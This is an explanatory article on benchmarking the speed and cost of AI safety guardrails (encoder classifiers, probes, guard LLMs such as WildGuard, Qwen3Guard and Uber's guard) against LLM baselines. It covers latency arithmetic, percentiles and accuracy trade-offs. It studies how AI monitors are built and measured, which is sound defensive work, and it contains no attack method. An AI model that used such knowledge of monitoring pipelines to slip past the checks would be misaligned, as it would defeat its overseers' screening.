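# How to compare the speed and cost of AI safety pipelines fairly with language-model baselines

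## What does a claim that a safety pipeline is faster or cheaper assert?

A safety pipeline is a set of checks that screens an AI system's inputs and outputs. A check can be a list of forbidden patterns, a small trained classifier, or a large language model (LLM) that reads and judges each message. People who build new pipelines often advertise them as many times faster or cheaper than an LLM-based system that does the same screening, called the LLM baseline.

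When a user types a prompt, an input check first screens it for harmful requests, personal data and jailbreaks (attempts to make the model break its rules). If the prompt passes, the main model writes an answer, and an output check screens that answer before the user sees it, because a harmless-looking prompt can still produce a harmful answer. Some products screen only prompts or only answers, according to *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, a comparison that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis ran with the chipmaker NVIDIA, which makes several of the tested models.

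Artificial Analysis calls a safety check "a tax on every request" because it adds delay and cost without adding a feature the user asked for. In some recent launches, safety reasoning used up to 16% of all computing power, according to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* explains that a model that reasons about each message is hard to scale across all content, so the company uses smaller, faster classifiers to select what the model reads, or runs the model in the background while the user carries on. Speed and cost therefore determine which checks run on every message and which run only on a selected few.

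### The systems that do the checking

The simplest checks are rules, which match text against fixed patterns. *GLiNER Guard* (Minko, Sadiekh and Kokuykin, 2026) uses rules for phone numbers, card numbers and tax identifiers, and a trained model for names and addresses, because recognising those depends on context. The model is an encoder classifier, which reads the whole text once and outputs a score for each label without generating any text. *GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) describes another encoder classifier, from the company Fastino. It takes the label names as part of its input and scores them all in one pass, including 14 categories of harm and 11 jailbreak strategies. Minko and colleagues also call their model GLiGuard for short, but the two are separate models developed from the same earlier model.

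A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes text. If the main model will process the prompt anyway, the probe can reuse its activations. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) reports 26 milliseconds for a probe that runs on its own and 4 milliseconds for one that shares the main model's pass. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reviews work that uses probes as the first stage of a cascade, a pipeline in which a stage that needs little compute decides most requests and passes the rest to one that needs more.

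Guard models are built only to judge whether a text is safe or breaks a policy. The best-known ones, such as Llama Guard, WildGuard, ShieldGemma and Qwen3Guard, are LLMs that generate their verdict as text. Many have 7 to 27 billion parameters (the trained numbers that make up a model), compared with 0.3 billion for GLiGuard. A developer can instead instruct a general LLM to make this judgment. Artificial Analysis did this with two of OpenAI's open models, using a short instruction of its own, and labelled the results exploratory.

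The newest option lies between a classifier and an LLM. In September 2026 the startup TypeSafe AI released Jev. Understanding AI's *Understanding Jev, the new model everyone is talking about* describes it as a model that takes questions with a fixed set of answers and returns a probability for each answer. Willison (2026), in *Jev introduces a new shape of LLM*, prefers the name "decision model" and notes that TypeSafe charges only for input. *Classifying Emails with Jev and the OpenAI Decisions API*, a test by the email-security company Abnormal, explains that the price is low because such models often process the text and every question in one pass, so an answer costs about as much as reading the input.

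### Prefill, decode and the time to a verdict

Reading is cheap next to writing because an LLM does the two differently. In the first phase, prefill, it processes the whole input in parallel and produces the first token of its output, a token being a word or a fragment of one. In the second phase, decode, it writes the remaining tokens one at a time, and each needs another pass through the model. Agrawal, Kedia and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating Performance of LLM Inference Systems*, add up the time of a request from three parts: the wait before processing starts, prefill, and decode. For a safety check it helps to count the steps around the model too:

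time to verdict = waiting + preprocessing + prefill + (output tokens × time per token) + overhead

Time to verdict runs from the request's arrival to the moment the product can act on the safe-or-unsafe decision. Preprocessing includes splitting the text into tokens and wrapping it in the policy instructions. Overhead is everything else, such as scheduling, network travel and parsing the verdict. Agrawal and colleagues cite work in which CPU overheads made up more than half of the latency. Prefill produces the first output token, so "output tokens" in the formula means only the tokens after the first.

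An example with invented numbers shows how much output format can affect a speed comparison. Suppose a guard model's latency consists of 2 ms of waiting, 1 ms of preprocessing, 20 ms of prefill, 80 ms of decoding (ten tokens after the first, at 8 ms each), and 3 ms of overhead, for a total of 106 ms. If the developer changes the output format so that the first token is the verdict, the total falls to 26 ms with the same model on the same machine. An encoder classifier that needs 5 ms for its single pass, with the same waiting, preprocessing and overhead, takes 11 ms. It is 9.6 times as fast as the guard model with the original output format and 2.4 times as fast as the guard model with the new one.

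Zaratiana and colleagues measured the same pattern when they timed Qwen3Guard-8B, which generates structured text, and ShieldGemma-27B, which generates a single Yes or No. On 64-token inputs, Qwen3Guard took 426 ms, while ShieldGemma took only 85 ms despite being much larger. At 1,024 tokens, Qwen3Guard's time rose by just 60 ms, to 486 ms, while ShieldGemma's rose by 229 ms, to 314 ms. Qwen3Guard spent most of its time generating output, which depends little on input length, whereas ShieldGemma spent most of its time processing the input.

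Time per token also varies with model size. *RealGuard* (2026) includes three control models that classify directly and generate about 15 tokens each. They take 29 ms at one billion parameters, 50 ms at three billion and 68 ms at eight billion.

### Latency, throughput and percentiles

Latency is the time one request takes, and throughput is the number of requests a system completes per second. Either can change without the other. For example, adding a second identical machine doubles throughput, but each request takes as long as before if requests were not already waiting in a queue.

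Batching, in which a machine processes several requests together, can increase the number of texts processed per second while making each user wait longer. Zaratiana and colleagues measured Qwen3Guard-8B at 2.5 texts per second one at a time and 19 per second in batches of 16, a more than sevenfold increase. At that rate, a batch takes about 0.84 seconds, so each user waits roughly twice as long as for a text processed alone.

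Latency also varies from request to request, so any single figure is a summary. P50 (the median), P95 and P99 are the latencies that 50, 95 and 99 percent of requests do not exceed. *Reflex-Guard* (2026) describes a filter that turns each prompt into a list of numbers and feeds it to a simple classifier. With logistic regression as the classifier, the filter's median latency was 40.85 ms, its mean 53.17 ms and its P99 325.80 ms. A claim that quoted only the median would be accurate but would leave out the slow requests. If slow requests occur at random, a user who sends 100 messages has a 63% chance of at least one delay longer than the P99.

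### Counting mistakes

A check that approves everything would be very fast, so speed means little without a measure of errors. Suppose a system screens 1,000 texts, of which 100 are harmful:

| | System flags it | System lets it through |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful text (100) | 90 | 10 |
| Harmless text (900) | 45 | 855 |

Recall is the share of harmful texts that the system catches, here 90 of 100, or 90%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless texts that it wrongly flags, here 45 of 900, or 5%. Some benchmarks, including Artificial Analysis's, instead report specificity, the share of harmless texts let through, here 95%. Precision is the share of flagged texts that are harmful, here 90 of 135, or 67%. F1 combines precision and recall as twice their product divided by their sum, here 0.77.

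F1 is the usual headline figure for accuracy, but it depends on the mix of harmful and harmless texts as well as the system. If the same system is given 10,000 texts that include the same 100 harmful ones, it still catches 90 of them and still flags 5% of the harmless texts, but that 5% is now 495 texts. Precision drops to 15% and F1 to 0.26.

### Three ways to say sixteen

Speedup is the baseline's time divided by the new system's time, under stated conditions. Zaratiana and colleagues claim that GLiGuard has up to 16 times higher throughput and 17 times lower latency than LLM-based guards. The latency figure compares GLiGuard's 26 ms with Qwen3Guard-8B's 426 ms, on 64-token inputs processed one at a time. Dividing the rounded numbers gives 16.4 (the paper prints 16.6), and 26 ms is about 6% of 426 ms, so "16 times faster" and "94% lower latency" are both fair descriptions. Percentages make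 small speedups look larger and large ones look smaller. A tenfold speedup reduces latency by 90%, and a hundredfold speedup raises that reduction only to 99%.

The claim of "16 times the throughput" is separate from the latency claim and comes from a different experiment, in which GLiGuard processed 133 texts per second and Qwen3Guard-8B processed 8.2, in batches of four with 256-token inputs. At that input length, GLiGuard's latency advantage was 13.2 times, not 16.6. Each headline figure is the best ratio from its own test, and their similarity is largely a coincidence.

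Throughput and latency gains can differ even when they are measured in the same setting. *Do Encoders Suffice?* (2026) compares a small encoder classifier with Llama Guard 4 at a batch size of eight and finds a 187-fold gain in throughput and a 199-fold reduction in median latency, from 717.6 to 3.6 ms. Claims that a system is cheaper usually depend on throughput. When two systems run on the same rented machine at the same hourly price and keep it busy, the one that completes more requests per hour costs less per request.

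### What a short claim omits

The invented claim "our pipeline is 16 times faster than an LLM" is only slightly less detailed than real ones. Almeida (2026), in *Introducing System One Models and Jev*, calls Jev "two orders of magnitude faster" than existing LLMs on comparable tasks. Tom's Hardware turned the company's figures into "193x faster and 445x cheaper" in the headline of *TypeSafe AI's Jev offers an alternative to LLMs*. A reader would need answers to seven questions to know what the invented claim asserts.

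- Which LLM? *Opir* (2026) presents four encoder classifiers as at least ten times faster than an 8-billion-parameter NVIDIA guard model and roughly 12 to 33 times faster than two others. Even the first figure does not hold for the whole family. The NVIDIA model's median was 97.63 ms and that of one multilingual Opir variant 15.60 ms, a factor of 6.3.
- Producing what output? A bare verdict takes less time than a verdict with categories or reasons. In *RealGuard*, an optional audit of the decision adds between 218 and 245 ms. OpenAI's *Build more responsive apps with the Decisions API* (2026) is more exact than most on both of these questions: it advertises answers to fixed-option questions "up to 10x faster" than the same model, GPT-6 Luna, gives through the company's ordinary text interface.
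- On which machine, with which software? *GuardNet* (2026) reports a classifier that is roughly 400 times faster than LLMs, at about 50 ms. Both ran on a CPU, so the LLMs must have needed around 20 seconds. Few operators would run a 7-billion-parameter model that way. On an RTX 3090 graphics processor, guard models of similar size take 50 to 90 ms, according to *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*. The serving engine, the software that runs a model for many requests, matters too; vLLM and SGLang are common ones.
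- For which requests? GLiGuard's latency advantage over Qwen3Guard-8B shrinks from 16.6 to 6.6 as the input grows from 64 to 1,024 tokens.
- At what load? The compact models of Minko and colleagues take about 20 ms for a single request on an A100 graphics processor. Under heavy traffic, with the server batching requests as they arrive, one of them handles 193 requests per second, and the promise about latency becomes a P99 below one second.
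- At what accuracy? ShieldGemma-27B was the fastest LLM baseline in the GLiGuard timings on every input length, and it had the lowest average F1 of the six guard models in the accuracy tests. A ratio says little about the value of a check unless the comparison is at matched quality, with both systems meeting the same recall and false-positive requirement on the same traffic.
- Timed between which points? The two components of *Reflex-Guard* add up to 37.97 ms with logistic regression, but a request takes 53.17 ms on average from end to end. The user's wait is longer again, because it includes the main model, so a check that is 16 times faster does not make the answer arrive 16 times sooner.

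With most of those answers supplied, GLiGuard's latency claim is that on one A100 at 16-bit precision, with 64-token inputs processed one at a time, GLiGuard takes a median of 26 ms and Qwen3Guard-8B, run through Hugging Face Transformers, takes 426 ms. Their average F1 scores on harmful prompts are 87.7 and 88.7, respectively. Zaratiana and colleagues publish all of this, though not in the abstract. In describing the timing protocol, they do not say whether the measured time includes tokenization. Because the test processes one text at a time, it also does not measure how either model performs when requests queue.

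## Which language-model baseline should the new system be compared with?

GLiNER Guard's fastest encoder is 39 times as fast as WildGuard and 2.7 times as fast as YuFeng-XGuard, although these two LLM guards are about the same size (7 and 8 billion parameters). In a table of single-request timings on an A100 graphics processor, Minko and colleagues report 19 ms for the encoder, 744 ms for WildGuard and 51 ms for YuFeng-XGuard. In the running text they mention only the comparison with WildGuard.

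YuFeng-XGuard is also the more accurate of the two LLM guards. Its F1, averaged over five benchmark scores, is 86.4, compared with 80.9 for WildGuard and 74.3 for the encoder. WildGuard also takes about 15 times as long as YuFeng-XGuard, so on these figures there is no reason to choose it. A developer who has to quote one number from the table should therefore quote the 2.7, and add that the encoder is faster but its average F1 is 12 points lower than YuFeng-XGuard's. The encoder trails YuFeng-XGuard by 6 points on the English prompts of the Aegis 2.0 benchmark (80.2 against 86.4) and by 29 points on the multilingual responses of PolyGuard (49.9 against 79.2).

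Minko and colleagues tested the accuracy of seven LLM guards but timed only these two, so the table does not show how fast the other five are.

### Output length explains most of the gap

WildGuard and YuFeng-XGuard are close in size, so prefill on the same prompt should take about the same time for both, but their outputs differ. *WildGuard* (2024) presents a model that writes out answers to three questions about each exchange: whether the prompt is harmful, whether the response is harmful, and whether the response is a refusal. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026), from a team at Alibaba, presents a model whose first output token is the verdict. That token's probability serves as a confidence score, and an operator who wants an explanation can let the model keep generating.

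Minko and colleagues do not state how many tokens either guard produced in their test, or which software ran them. In a separate test, *RealGuard* reports an average of 20.85 tokens for WildGuard and 1.34 for YuFeng-XGuard. If the outputs were equally long in the GLiNER Guard test, WildGuard took about 36 ms per token and YuFeng-XGuard about 38 ms. These similar times are circumstantial evidence, but they suggest that output length accounts for almost all of the difference between WildGuard's 744 ms and YuFeng-XGuard's 51 ms. The 39-fold speedup over WildGuard would then be due mainly to the length of WildGuard's answers, about 21 tokens each. Minko and colleagues list differing "serving assumptions" among the limits of their comparison between encoders and LLM guards.

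*RealGuard* reports quite different speeds for the same guards. With texts in batches of eight, WildGuard takes 74 ms and YuFeng-XGuard 33.80 ms, a 2.2-fold gap instead of 15-fold. Including the time YuFeng-XGuard needs to write its explanation adds 1,159 ms, which moves it from one of the fastest guards in that test to one of the slowest.

WildGuard's extra tokens can be worth the time they take. A product that must detect whether its model refused a request can use WildGuard's third answer, which YuFeng-XGuard doesn't provide. The GLiNER Guard encoder can find names and addresses in the same pass that classifies the text. YuFeng-XGuard would need a second system to do that, so the ratio of 2.7 understates the encoder's advantage for a product that needs both classification and detection of names and addresses. Before timing anything, the developer should list the outputs the product will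 act on and have each system produce only those.

### Guards that reason before they answer

Some LLM guards write their reasoning before they give a verdict. GuardReasoner, the usual example, writes about 270 tokens of reasoning before its labels. It is an attractive baseline for anyone with a faster method because it is accurate and very slow.

RealGuard starts from GuardReasoner's trained weights and, during training, gradually replaces the written reasoning with "latent" steps. In a latent step, the model feeds its last internal state back in as its next input without turning it into a word. The model takes at most six of these steps, stopping early if it puts the probability that its reasoning is finished above 0.7, and then writes its labels. *RealGuard* reports speedups of 12.6 to 15.7 times over GuardReasoner across three model sizes. The table below compares the largest version with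 other guards from the same test. The F1 scores are for harmful requests.

| Guard | Time per text (ms) | Tokens written | F1 on requests | Speedup of RealGuard-8B over it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GuardReasoner-8B | 792 | 285 | 81.0 | 13.9 |
| WildGuard-7B | 74 | 21 | 77.8 | 1.3 |
| Label-only control, 8B | 67.7 | 15 | 81.6 | 1.2 |
| CoLaGuard-8B | 58.7 | 13 | 79.4 | 1.03 |
| RealGuard-8B | 56.8 | 15 | 82.8 | – |
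| Qwen3Guard-4B | 54.3 | 12 | 83.7 | 0.95 |
| ThinkGuard-8B | 37.5 | 7 | 78.8 | 0.66 |
| YuFeng-XGuard-8B | 33.8 | 1 | 80.2 | 0.59 |
| Llama Guard 3-8B | 29.0 | 3 | 68.8 | 0.51 |

RealGuard-8B is almost 14 times as fast as GuardReasoner but slower than four other guards. ThinkGuard, which gives its label before its explanation, takes 37.51 ms, but its F1 averaged over three tasks is 6.4 points below RealGuard-8B's. Qwen3Guard-4B is slightly faster than RealGuard-8B, and its three-task average is only 0.4 points lower (84.5 against 84.9). That average depends on how Qwen3Guard's "controversial" label, which falls between safe and unsafe, is counted. The figures above count it as safe, and with that setting Qwen3Guard-4B catches 78% of harmful requests, compared with 88% for RealGuard-8B.

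The label-only control is the most informative baseline. RealGuard's developers trained it from the same GuardReasoner weights and with the same settings as RealGuard, but on the labels alone. It is 11.7 times as fast as GuardReasoner, so most of RealGuard's 13.9-fold speedup comes from leaving out the written reasoning, which doesn't require latent steps. Leaving it out changes accuracy little. The control's three-task average is 1.0 point below GuardReasoner's at 8 billion parameters and 0.5 points above it at 3 billion, although some of this accuracy may come from the reasoning data used to train its starting weights.

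RealGuard's gain over the control is in accuracy, about 2 points at the largest size. The remaining 1.2-fold difference in speed is hard to attribute to the method. RealGuard writes as many tokens as the control and also takes latent steps, so it should be slightly slower. At 3 billion parameters, the two take almost the same time.

*RealGuard* also claims up to 166.7 times fewer reasoning tokens. That figure is the ratio of GuardReasoner's 268.56 written reasoning tokens to an average of 1.61 latent steps, and it excludes the labels, which both models must also write. With the labels included, the reduction is about 17-fold.

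Sai, Wen and Chen (2026), in *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning*, make a similar comparison for CoLaGuard, a guard that always takes six latent steps. They trained it on GuardReasoner's training set, minus the refusal task, and timed both models on an H100. GuardReasoner-8B took 4,407.8 ms per query and CoLaGuard-8B took 342.0 ms, a 12.9-fold speedup. Their F1 scores, averaged over prompt and response benchmarks, were practically the same (83.77 and 83.78). The speedup seems reliable, since *RealGuard* reports a ratio of 13.5 between the same two guards, even though its absolute times are five to six times shorter.

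To their credit, Sai and colleagues also time a faster baseline, Llama Guard 3. It takes 110.56 ms, under a third of CoLaGuard's time, but its F1 is more than 8 points lower. They do not time WildGuard, whose prompt and response F1 scores in their tables average 82.5, only 1.3 points below CoLaGuard. According to the times in *RealGuard*, CoLaGuard is 1.3 times as fast as WildGuard. For a user willing to give up 1.3 points of F1, the relevant speedup is therefore 1.3 times, not 12.9.

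GuardReasoner is a good baseline for testing whether a model can keep the accuracy of written reasoning without writing it out. When both models have about the same size, training data and F1, the ratio of their run times isolates the time spent writing the reasoning. An operator can use this ratio to estimate the time saved by switching only if they run GuardReasoner now. An operator who allows 100 ms for a check would never have deployed GuardReasoner because it is too slow.

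### Stopping the clock at the label

If a guard gives its verdict before its explanation, the product can act on the verdict while the model is still writing. *Protect* (Avinash, Pareek and Hada, 2025) reports the timing of both for a guard of the same name, which the company FutureAGI built on Google's small Gemma-3n model to check text, images and audio. In the version timed, the model writes a label (passed or failed) and then an explanation, and the server streams the tokens. On text, the label's closing tag arrived after a median of 65 ms and the end of the explanation after 653 ms. The product blocks or releases the message as soon as the label is complete, and later stores the explanation for auditors.

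An encoder that takes 20 ms would be 3.3 times as fast as Protect if timing stops when Protect outputs its label, and 33 times as fast if timing stops when it finishes its explanation. Automatic blocking needs only the label, so 3.3 is the right ratio. The ratio of 33 applies only if someone, such as a human moderator, has to read the explanation before acting, and the encoder is then a poor substitute because it gives no explanation.

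A guard model can give its label early only if it writes the label before its reasoning. GuardReasoner reasons first, so its label cannot arrive early. SingGuard also reasons first by default. According to the model card, *SingGuard 8b*, the standard template produces a detailed assessment before the final answer, and a user who wants a quick verdict has to select a "fast" option. Waiting for the reasoning may not improve the verdict. Avinash and colleagues trained versions of Protect with and without written reasoning before the label. On text, the versions that reasoned first had lower F1 on violations in all four categories tested, for example 78.2 against 82.7 on toxicity and 61.2 against 69.3 on privacy.

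They also ran a test close to a one-token comparison. They served Protect, WildGuard and Llama Guard 4 with vLLM on one H100 and capped the output at two tokens. WildGuard's median time was 21.55 ms, about 1/35 of its time in the GLiNER Guard test, although the H100 is faster than the A100. Protect's median was 26.38 ms.

These figures are lower bounds on the time to a verdict. WildGuard's three answers take about 21 tokens, or seven each, so two tokens are probably too few to reach the first answer. Protect takes a median of 65 ms to complete its label, compared with 26 ms in the capped test. Avinash and colleagues report no accuracy for the capped models, and accuracy cannot be measured if the output stops before the verdict.

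### Uber's guard: 30 billion parameters and one token

The best-documented LLM guard built for speed is Uber's. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a check that keeps a customer-facing AI agent within its role. For example, a ride-booking assistant should refuse to give medical advice or leak data. The check runs on each request before it reaches the agent and on each response before it reaches the user, so it delays each exchange twice. Uber's target was a P90 latency below 100 ms per call.

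Uber's team considered four designs. The first compared each request with stored examples by similarity. It was the fastest, but it needed a separate collection of examples for each agent and handled unfamiliar requests poorly. The second, a fine-tuned classifier, did well on the agents in its training data and worse on new ones. The third, a hybrid of similarity search and an LLM, was accurate, but the team would have had to maintain both. Uber chose the fourth, an LLM that reads a written description of what the agent may and may not do, because the team can change the policy just by editing the text. A developer who offers Uber an encoder several times faster would also have to show that the encoder works for a new agent on the agent's first day.

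Commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic could not meet the limit consistently, because requests had to travel to outside servers. The team therefore compared open models on its own machines:

| Model | Median time | Legitimate requests approved | Adversarial requests approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 81 ms | 49–67% | 11% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 95 ms | 99–100% | 15% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 150 ms | 96–99% | 7% |
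| Qwen2.5-7B | 168 ms | 77–84% | 12% |
| Qwen3-8B | 170 ms | 85–93% | 7% |

The fastest model is useless as a guard because it rejects between a third and a half of legitimate requests. Uber deployed Qwen3-30B-A3B, accepting that it lets through more adversarial requests than any other model in the table. It is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token, so it can be faster than models with 7 or 8 billion parameters that use all of them for every token. A baseline's total number of parameters is therefore a poor guide to its speed.

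Uber then built the serving system around the task. The model outputs only one token, allow or block, so almost all the work is prefill, the processing of the input. About 93% of the input is instructions and policy text that are the same in every request. The engine processes that part once and keeps the intermediate results in memory for reuse, and a router sends each request to a machine that already holds the relevant results. This leaves about 70 tokens to process in a 1,000-token prompt. The system rejects prompts longer than 4,096 tokens, which make up 2.1% of production traffic, before they reach a graphics processor. It stores the weights at 8-bit precision and uses vLLM as the engine, running on NVIDIA's Dynamo framework.

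This design had a median time of 19 to 25 ms and a P90 of 57 to 61 ms at loads from 5 to 50 requests per second on a single accelerator. The P99 rose from 77 ms at the lowest load to 104 ms at the highest, and crossed 100 ms at 30 requests per second.

The table for choosing a model, however, lists the same model at 95 ms, and Pal and colleagues do not reconcile this with the figure of 19 to 25 ms. The new serving system cut latency by about 30% compared with Uber's earlier general-purpose system, which would explain only a drop from 95 ms to about 66 ms. The lower figure covers the model call alone, without network or application overhead, and only prompts under the length cap. The test behind the 95 ms figure may have included some of that overhead, used longer prompts, or not reused the shared instructions, but the paper does not give enough detail to tell. A rival classifier that takes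 10 ms would show a speedup of 9.5 against the 95 ms figure but only about 2 against the lower one.

A median of 19 to 25 ms shows that an LLM guard doesn't always take hundreds of milliseconds. It is also close to the 19 ms of GLiNER Guard's encoder, but we can't tell from these figures which system is faster, because the two ran on different inputs and did different jobs, and Uber does not name its accelerator. Similar latencies also don't mean that the two cost the same to run, since an encoder with 145 million parameters leaves far more of a processor free.

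A general LLM used as a baseline will look inaccurate as well as slow if a developer spends months on the rival system but writes only a two-line prompt for the LLM. Uber's accuracy tests show how much the prompt matters. On the company's own benchmark, the guard reached 85.7% accuracy when its prompt held only a generic description of the agent, and it approved 25.0% of the messages it should have blocked. The team then added a list of permitted requests and revised the wording once after studying the mistakes. Accuracy rose to 95.9%, and the share of messages wrongly approved fell to 4.7%. The results were almost the same on messages that hadn't been used in the revision.

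### Five baselines to include

Five baselines cover most of the questions about a speed claim, though no single one covers them all. The table compares them with GLiNER Guard's encoder, which takes 19 ms and has an F1 of 74.3.

| Baseline | Result for GLiNER Guard's encoder |
|---|---|
| An established guard as shipped | 39-fold speedup over WildGuard, if 744 ms reflects its standard setup |
| The same guard with a one-token verdict | Not measured; roughly 2- to 3-fold at 36 to 51 ms per token |
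| The strongest guard within the latency limit | 2.7-fold over YuFeng-XGuard, which scores 12 points higher, if the limit is above 51 ms |
| An LLM trained on the same data | Not measured |
| A trivial rule | Not measured for safety |

**The guard as shipped** can be a fair baseline, even for a claim of a large speedup, because people do run guards that way. Few teams have Uber's engineers, and a small company that copies the sample code from a model's page gets the speed of that code. The comparison is right when the buyer runs the guard in that configuration today and would replace it rather than tune it. It is also right when the buyer cannot change the configuration, as with a hosted service, or needs the long output. The claim should then name the guard, its settings and its software, and not say "faster than LLMs".

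Comparing systems as shipped is the wrong way to gather evidence about kinds of model, and it is unfair when the developers have tuned only their own system. Minko and colleagues tried three runtimes for their encoder under load and raised its throughput by almost a third, but report no such effort for the LLM guards. "As shipped" can also mean either the sample code or the recommended deployment setup. FriendliAI's *Qwen3Guard Gen 8B*, a hosting company's copy of the model's documentation, contains sample code that generates up to 128 tokens through the Transformers library, followed by instructions to use SGLang or vLLM for deployment. A test that runs the sample code, as the GLiGuard test appears to, measures a setup that the documentation does not recommend for production.

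One useful baseline is **the same guard with a one-token verdict**, which shows how much of the speedup comes from the new model rather than from a shorter output. It often needs no retraining. If a guard always begins its answer with the same words, the developer can put those words at the end of the prompt, so that the first token the model generates is the verdict. The first answer should stay the same, because the model still receives the same text before giving it. If the guard gives several answers, the later ones may change when they are generated this way, because the model no longer receives its earlier answers first.

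The accuracy therefore needs to be tested again. *WildGuard* trained a separate model for each of the three questions on the same data. On public benchmarks, these single-question models matched WildGuard on prompts (an F1 of 86.0 against 86.1) but scored 6 points lower on responses (76.4 against 82.4), so shortening the output can reduce accuracy on one task without affecting another.

One baseline should be **the most accurate guard within the latency limit**. The developer first sets the limit by how much delay the product can tolerate, and the choice of guard depends on that limit. In the *RealGuard* test, Qwen3Guard-4B has the highest three-task average of the existing guards under 60 ms. With a limit of 35 ms, the best existing guard is Qwen3Guard-0.6B, which averages 83.0 and takes 33 ms. The smallest RealGuard model averages 82.9 and takes 27 ms, so it is only 1.2 times as fast as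 Qwen3Guard-0.6B, although it is 15.7 times as fast as GuardReasoner. Of the five baselines, this one matters most to a buyer because it is the guard they could install instead.

**One useful baseline is an LLM trained on the same data as the new system.** A new system often comes with new training data, and without this baseline readers can't tell whether its accuracy comes from the system or the data. The label-only control in *RealGuard* is a good example, and CoLaGuard's comparison with GuardReasoner comes close. GLiNER Guard has no such baseline. Minko and colleagues trained their encoders on 467,273 examples, partly from WildGuard's dataset and partly from internal sources, and compared them with LLM guards trained on other mixtures. A small LLM trained on the same examples to answer in one token would show how much of the result is due to the encoder.

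**A trivial rule.** A keyword list takes almost no time to check, so a system that does not clearly outperform one cannot be justified by its speed. *WildGuard* included such a rule in its test of refusal detection, where the rule reached an F1 of 66.3 and beat nine of the thirteen other systems, including Llama Guard 2 and OpenAI's moderation service. Most of the nine were harm detectors used as substitutes for refusal detectors. When *WildGuard* restricted the test to harmful prompts, where a harmless response is usually a refusal, the rule beat only two systems. If a keyword list outperforms expensive models, the models may be weak at the task, or the test may measure something they were not built to do.

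## What hardware and serving software must the two systems share?

Zaratiana and colleagues timed Qwen3Guard-4B and Qwen3Guard-8B against GLiGuard on 64-token inputs. The two Qwen3Guard models took almost the same time, 421 and 426 ms, even though the 4B model has half as many parameters. If the graphics processor (GPU) had limited their speed, the smaller model should have been nearly twice as fast. The software that ran them was probably the limit. If so, part of GLiGuard's 16-fold speedup is due to that software being slow.

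Every model in this test ran on the same A100 with 80 GB of memory, at 16-bit precision, but the software differed. GLiGuard ran as a single pass in PyTorch, a standard library for neural networks, while the LLM guards ran through "generate", a general-purpose function in the Hugging Face Transformers library. An encoder and an LLM can't run on identical software, so a fair test should run each system on software as good as a competent operator would choose for it.

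| Model | Latency at 64 tokens (ms) | Latency at 1,024 tokens (ms) | Texts per second, one at a time | Texts per second, batches of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLiGuard (0.3B) | 26 | 73 | 34 | 253 |
| ShieldGemma-27B | 85 | 314 | 11.3 | 19.6 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 426 | 486 | 2.5 | 19 |
| Qwen3Guard-4B | 421 | 454 | 2.35 | 2.33 |

The throughput of Qwen3Guard-4B also suggests a software problem, because it stays near 2.3 texts per second at every batch size from 1 to 16. At that rate a batch of 16 takes 6.9 seconds, while the larger 8B model finishes the same batch in 0.84 seconds. The test code probably processed the 4B model's batch one text at a time. Using the 4B model as the baseline would give a 109-fold speedup. Zaratiana and colleagues calculate their speedups from the 8B model instead, though they do not comment on the 4B model's unusual results.

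GLiGuard's speedup over ShieldGemma-27B, which generates a single token, is only 3.3-fold at 64 tokens and 4.3-fold at 1,024. ShieldGemma is a poor guard in this comparison, with an average F1 on prompts of 69.6 against GLiGuard's 87.7, so the 3.3-fold speedup is no better as a summary than the 16-fold one.

One of ShieldGemma's figures is also doubtful. A rate of 11.3 texts per second at 256 tokens works out to 88 ms per text, but the latency listed for that length is 138 ms. The two measurements agree to within 10% for the other three models.

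### How fast could the guards have run?

A rough calculation gives the shortest time in which a GPU can write a token. For each new token, the GPU has to read all of the model's weights from its memory, so

minimum time per token = size of the weights ÷ memory bandwidth

A model with 8 billion parameters at 16-bit precision has 16 GB of weights. An A100 with 80 GB of memory reads about 2,000 GB per second, so reading the weights to generate each token takes at least 8 ms. Agrawal and colleagues find more generally that memory limits the speed of decode and computation limits the speed of prefill.

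We need the length of the guards' output to compare this floor with the measured times, but Zaratiana and colleagues do not report it. In the RealGuard test, Qwen3Guard-4B wrote 12 tokens on average. The 8B version uses the same output format, so we assume 12 tokens for both in the table.

| Model | Weights (GB) | Minimum per pass (ms) | Passes | Minimum total (ms) | Measured at 64 tokens (ms) | Measured ÷ minimum |
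|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 16 | 8 | 12 | 96 | 426 | 4.4 |
| Qwen3Guard-4B | 8 | 4 | 12 | 48 | 421 | 8.8 |
| ShieldGemma-27B | 54 | 27 | 1 | 27 | 85 | 3.1 |
| GLiGuard | 0.6 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 26 | 87 |

The two Qwen3Guard models took about 35 ms per token, far above the minimum for each. Longer outputs could explain this, but only if the 8B model generated 53 tokens and the 4B model 105, and there is no reason for the smaller model to generate twice as many.

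The software handled prefill, the stage when the model reads the input, well, and most of the lost time was in decode. A model does about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each input token, and an A100 can do at most 312 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision. Lengthening the input from 64 to 1,024 tokens should therefore add at least 49 ms for the 8B model, 25 ms for the 4B and 166 ms for ShieldGemma. The measured increases are 60, 33 and 229 ms, all within 40% of the minimum.

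The probable cause is the time it takes to start work on the GPU. A model runs as a long series of small programs called kernels, and the computer's main processor (CPU) has to start each one. If starting a kernel takes longer than running it, the GPU sits idle between kernels. The time per token then depends on the number of layers in the model, and Qwen3Guard-4B and Qwen3Guard-8B both have 36. WildGuard fits this pattern too. It took about 36 ms per token in the GLiNER Guard test, also on an A100, although the minimum for a model of its size is about 7 ms.

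Encoders have the same problem. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (Islam and Surdeanu, 2026) reports times for three sizes of LEG, an encoder classifier that also marks the words that made a prompt look unsafe. On an H100, with one prompt at a time, the version with 12 layers and 22 million parameters took 7.81 ms. The version with 86 million parameters, also with 12 layers, took 8.28 ms, which is 6% longer. The largest, with 24 layers and 304 million parameters, took 14.57 ms, which is 76% longer than the 86-million-parameter version.

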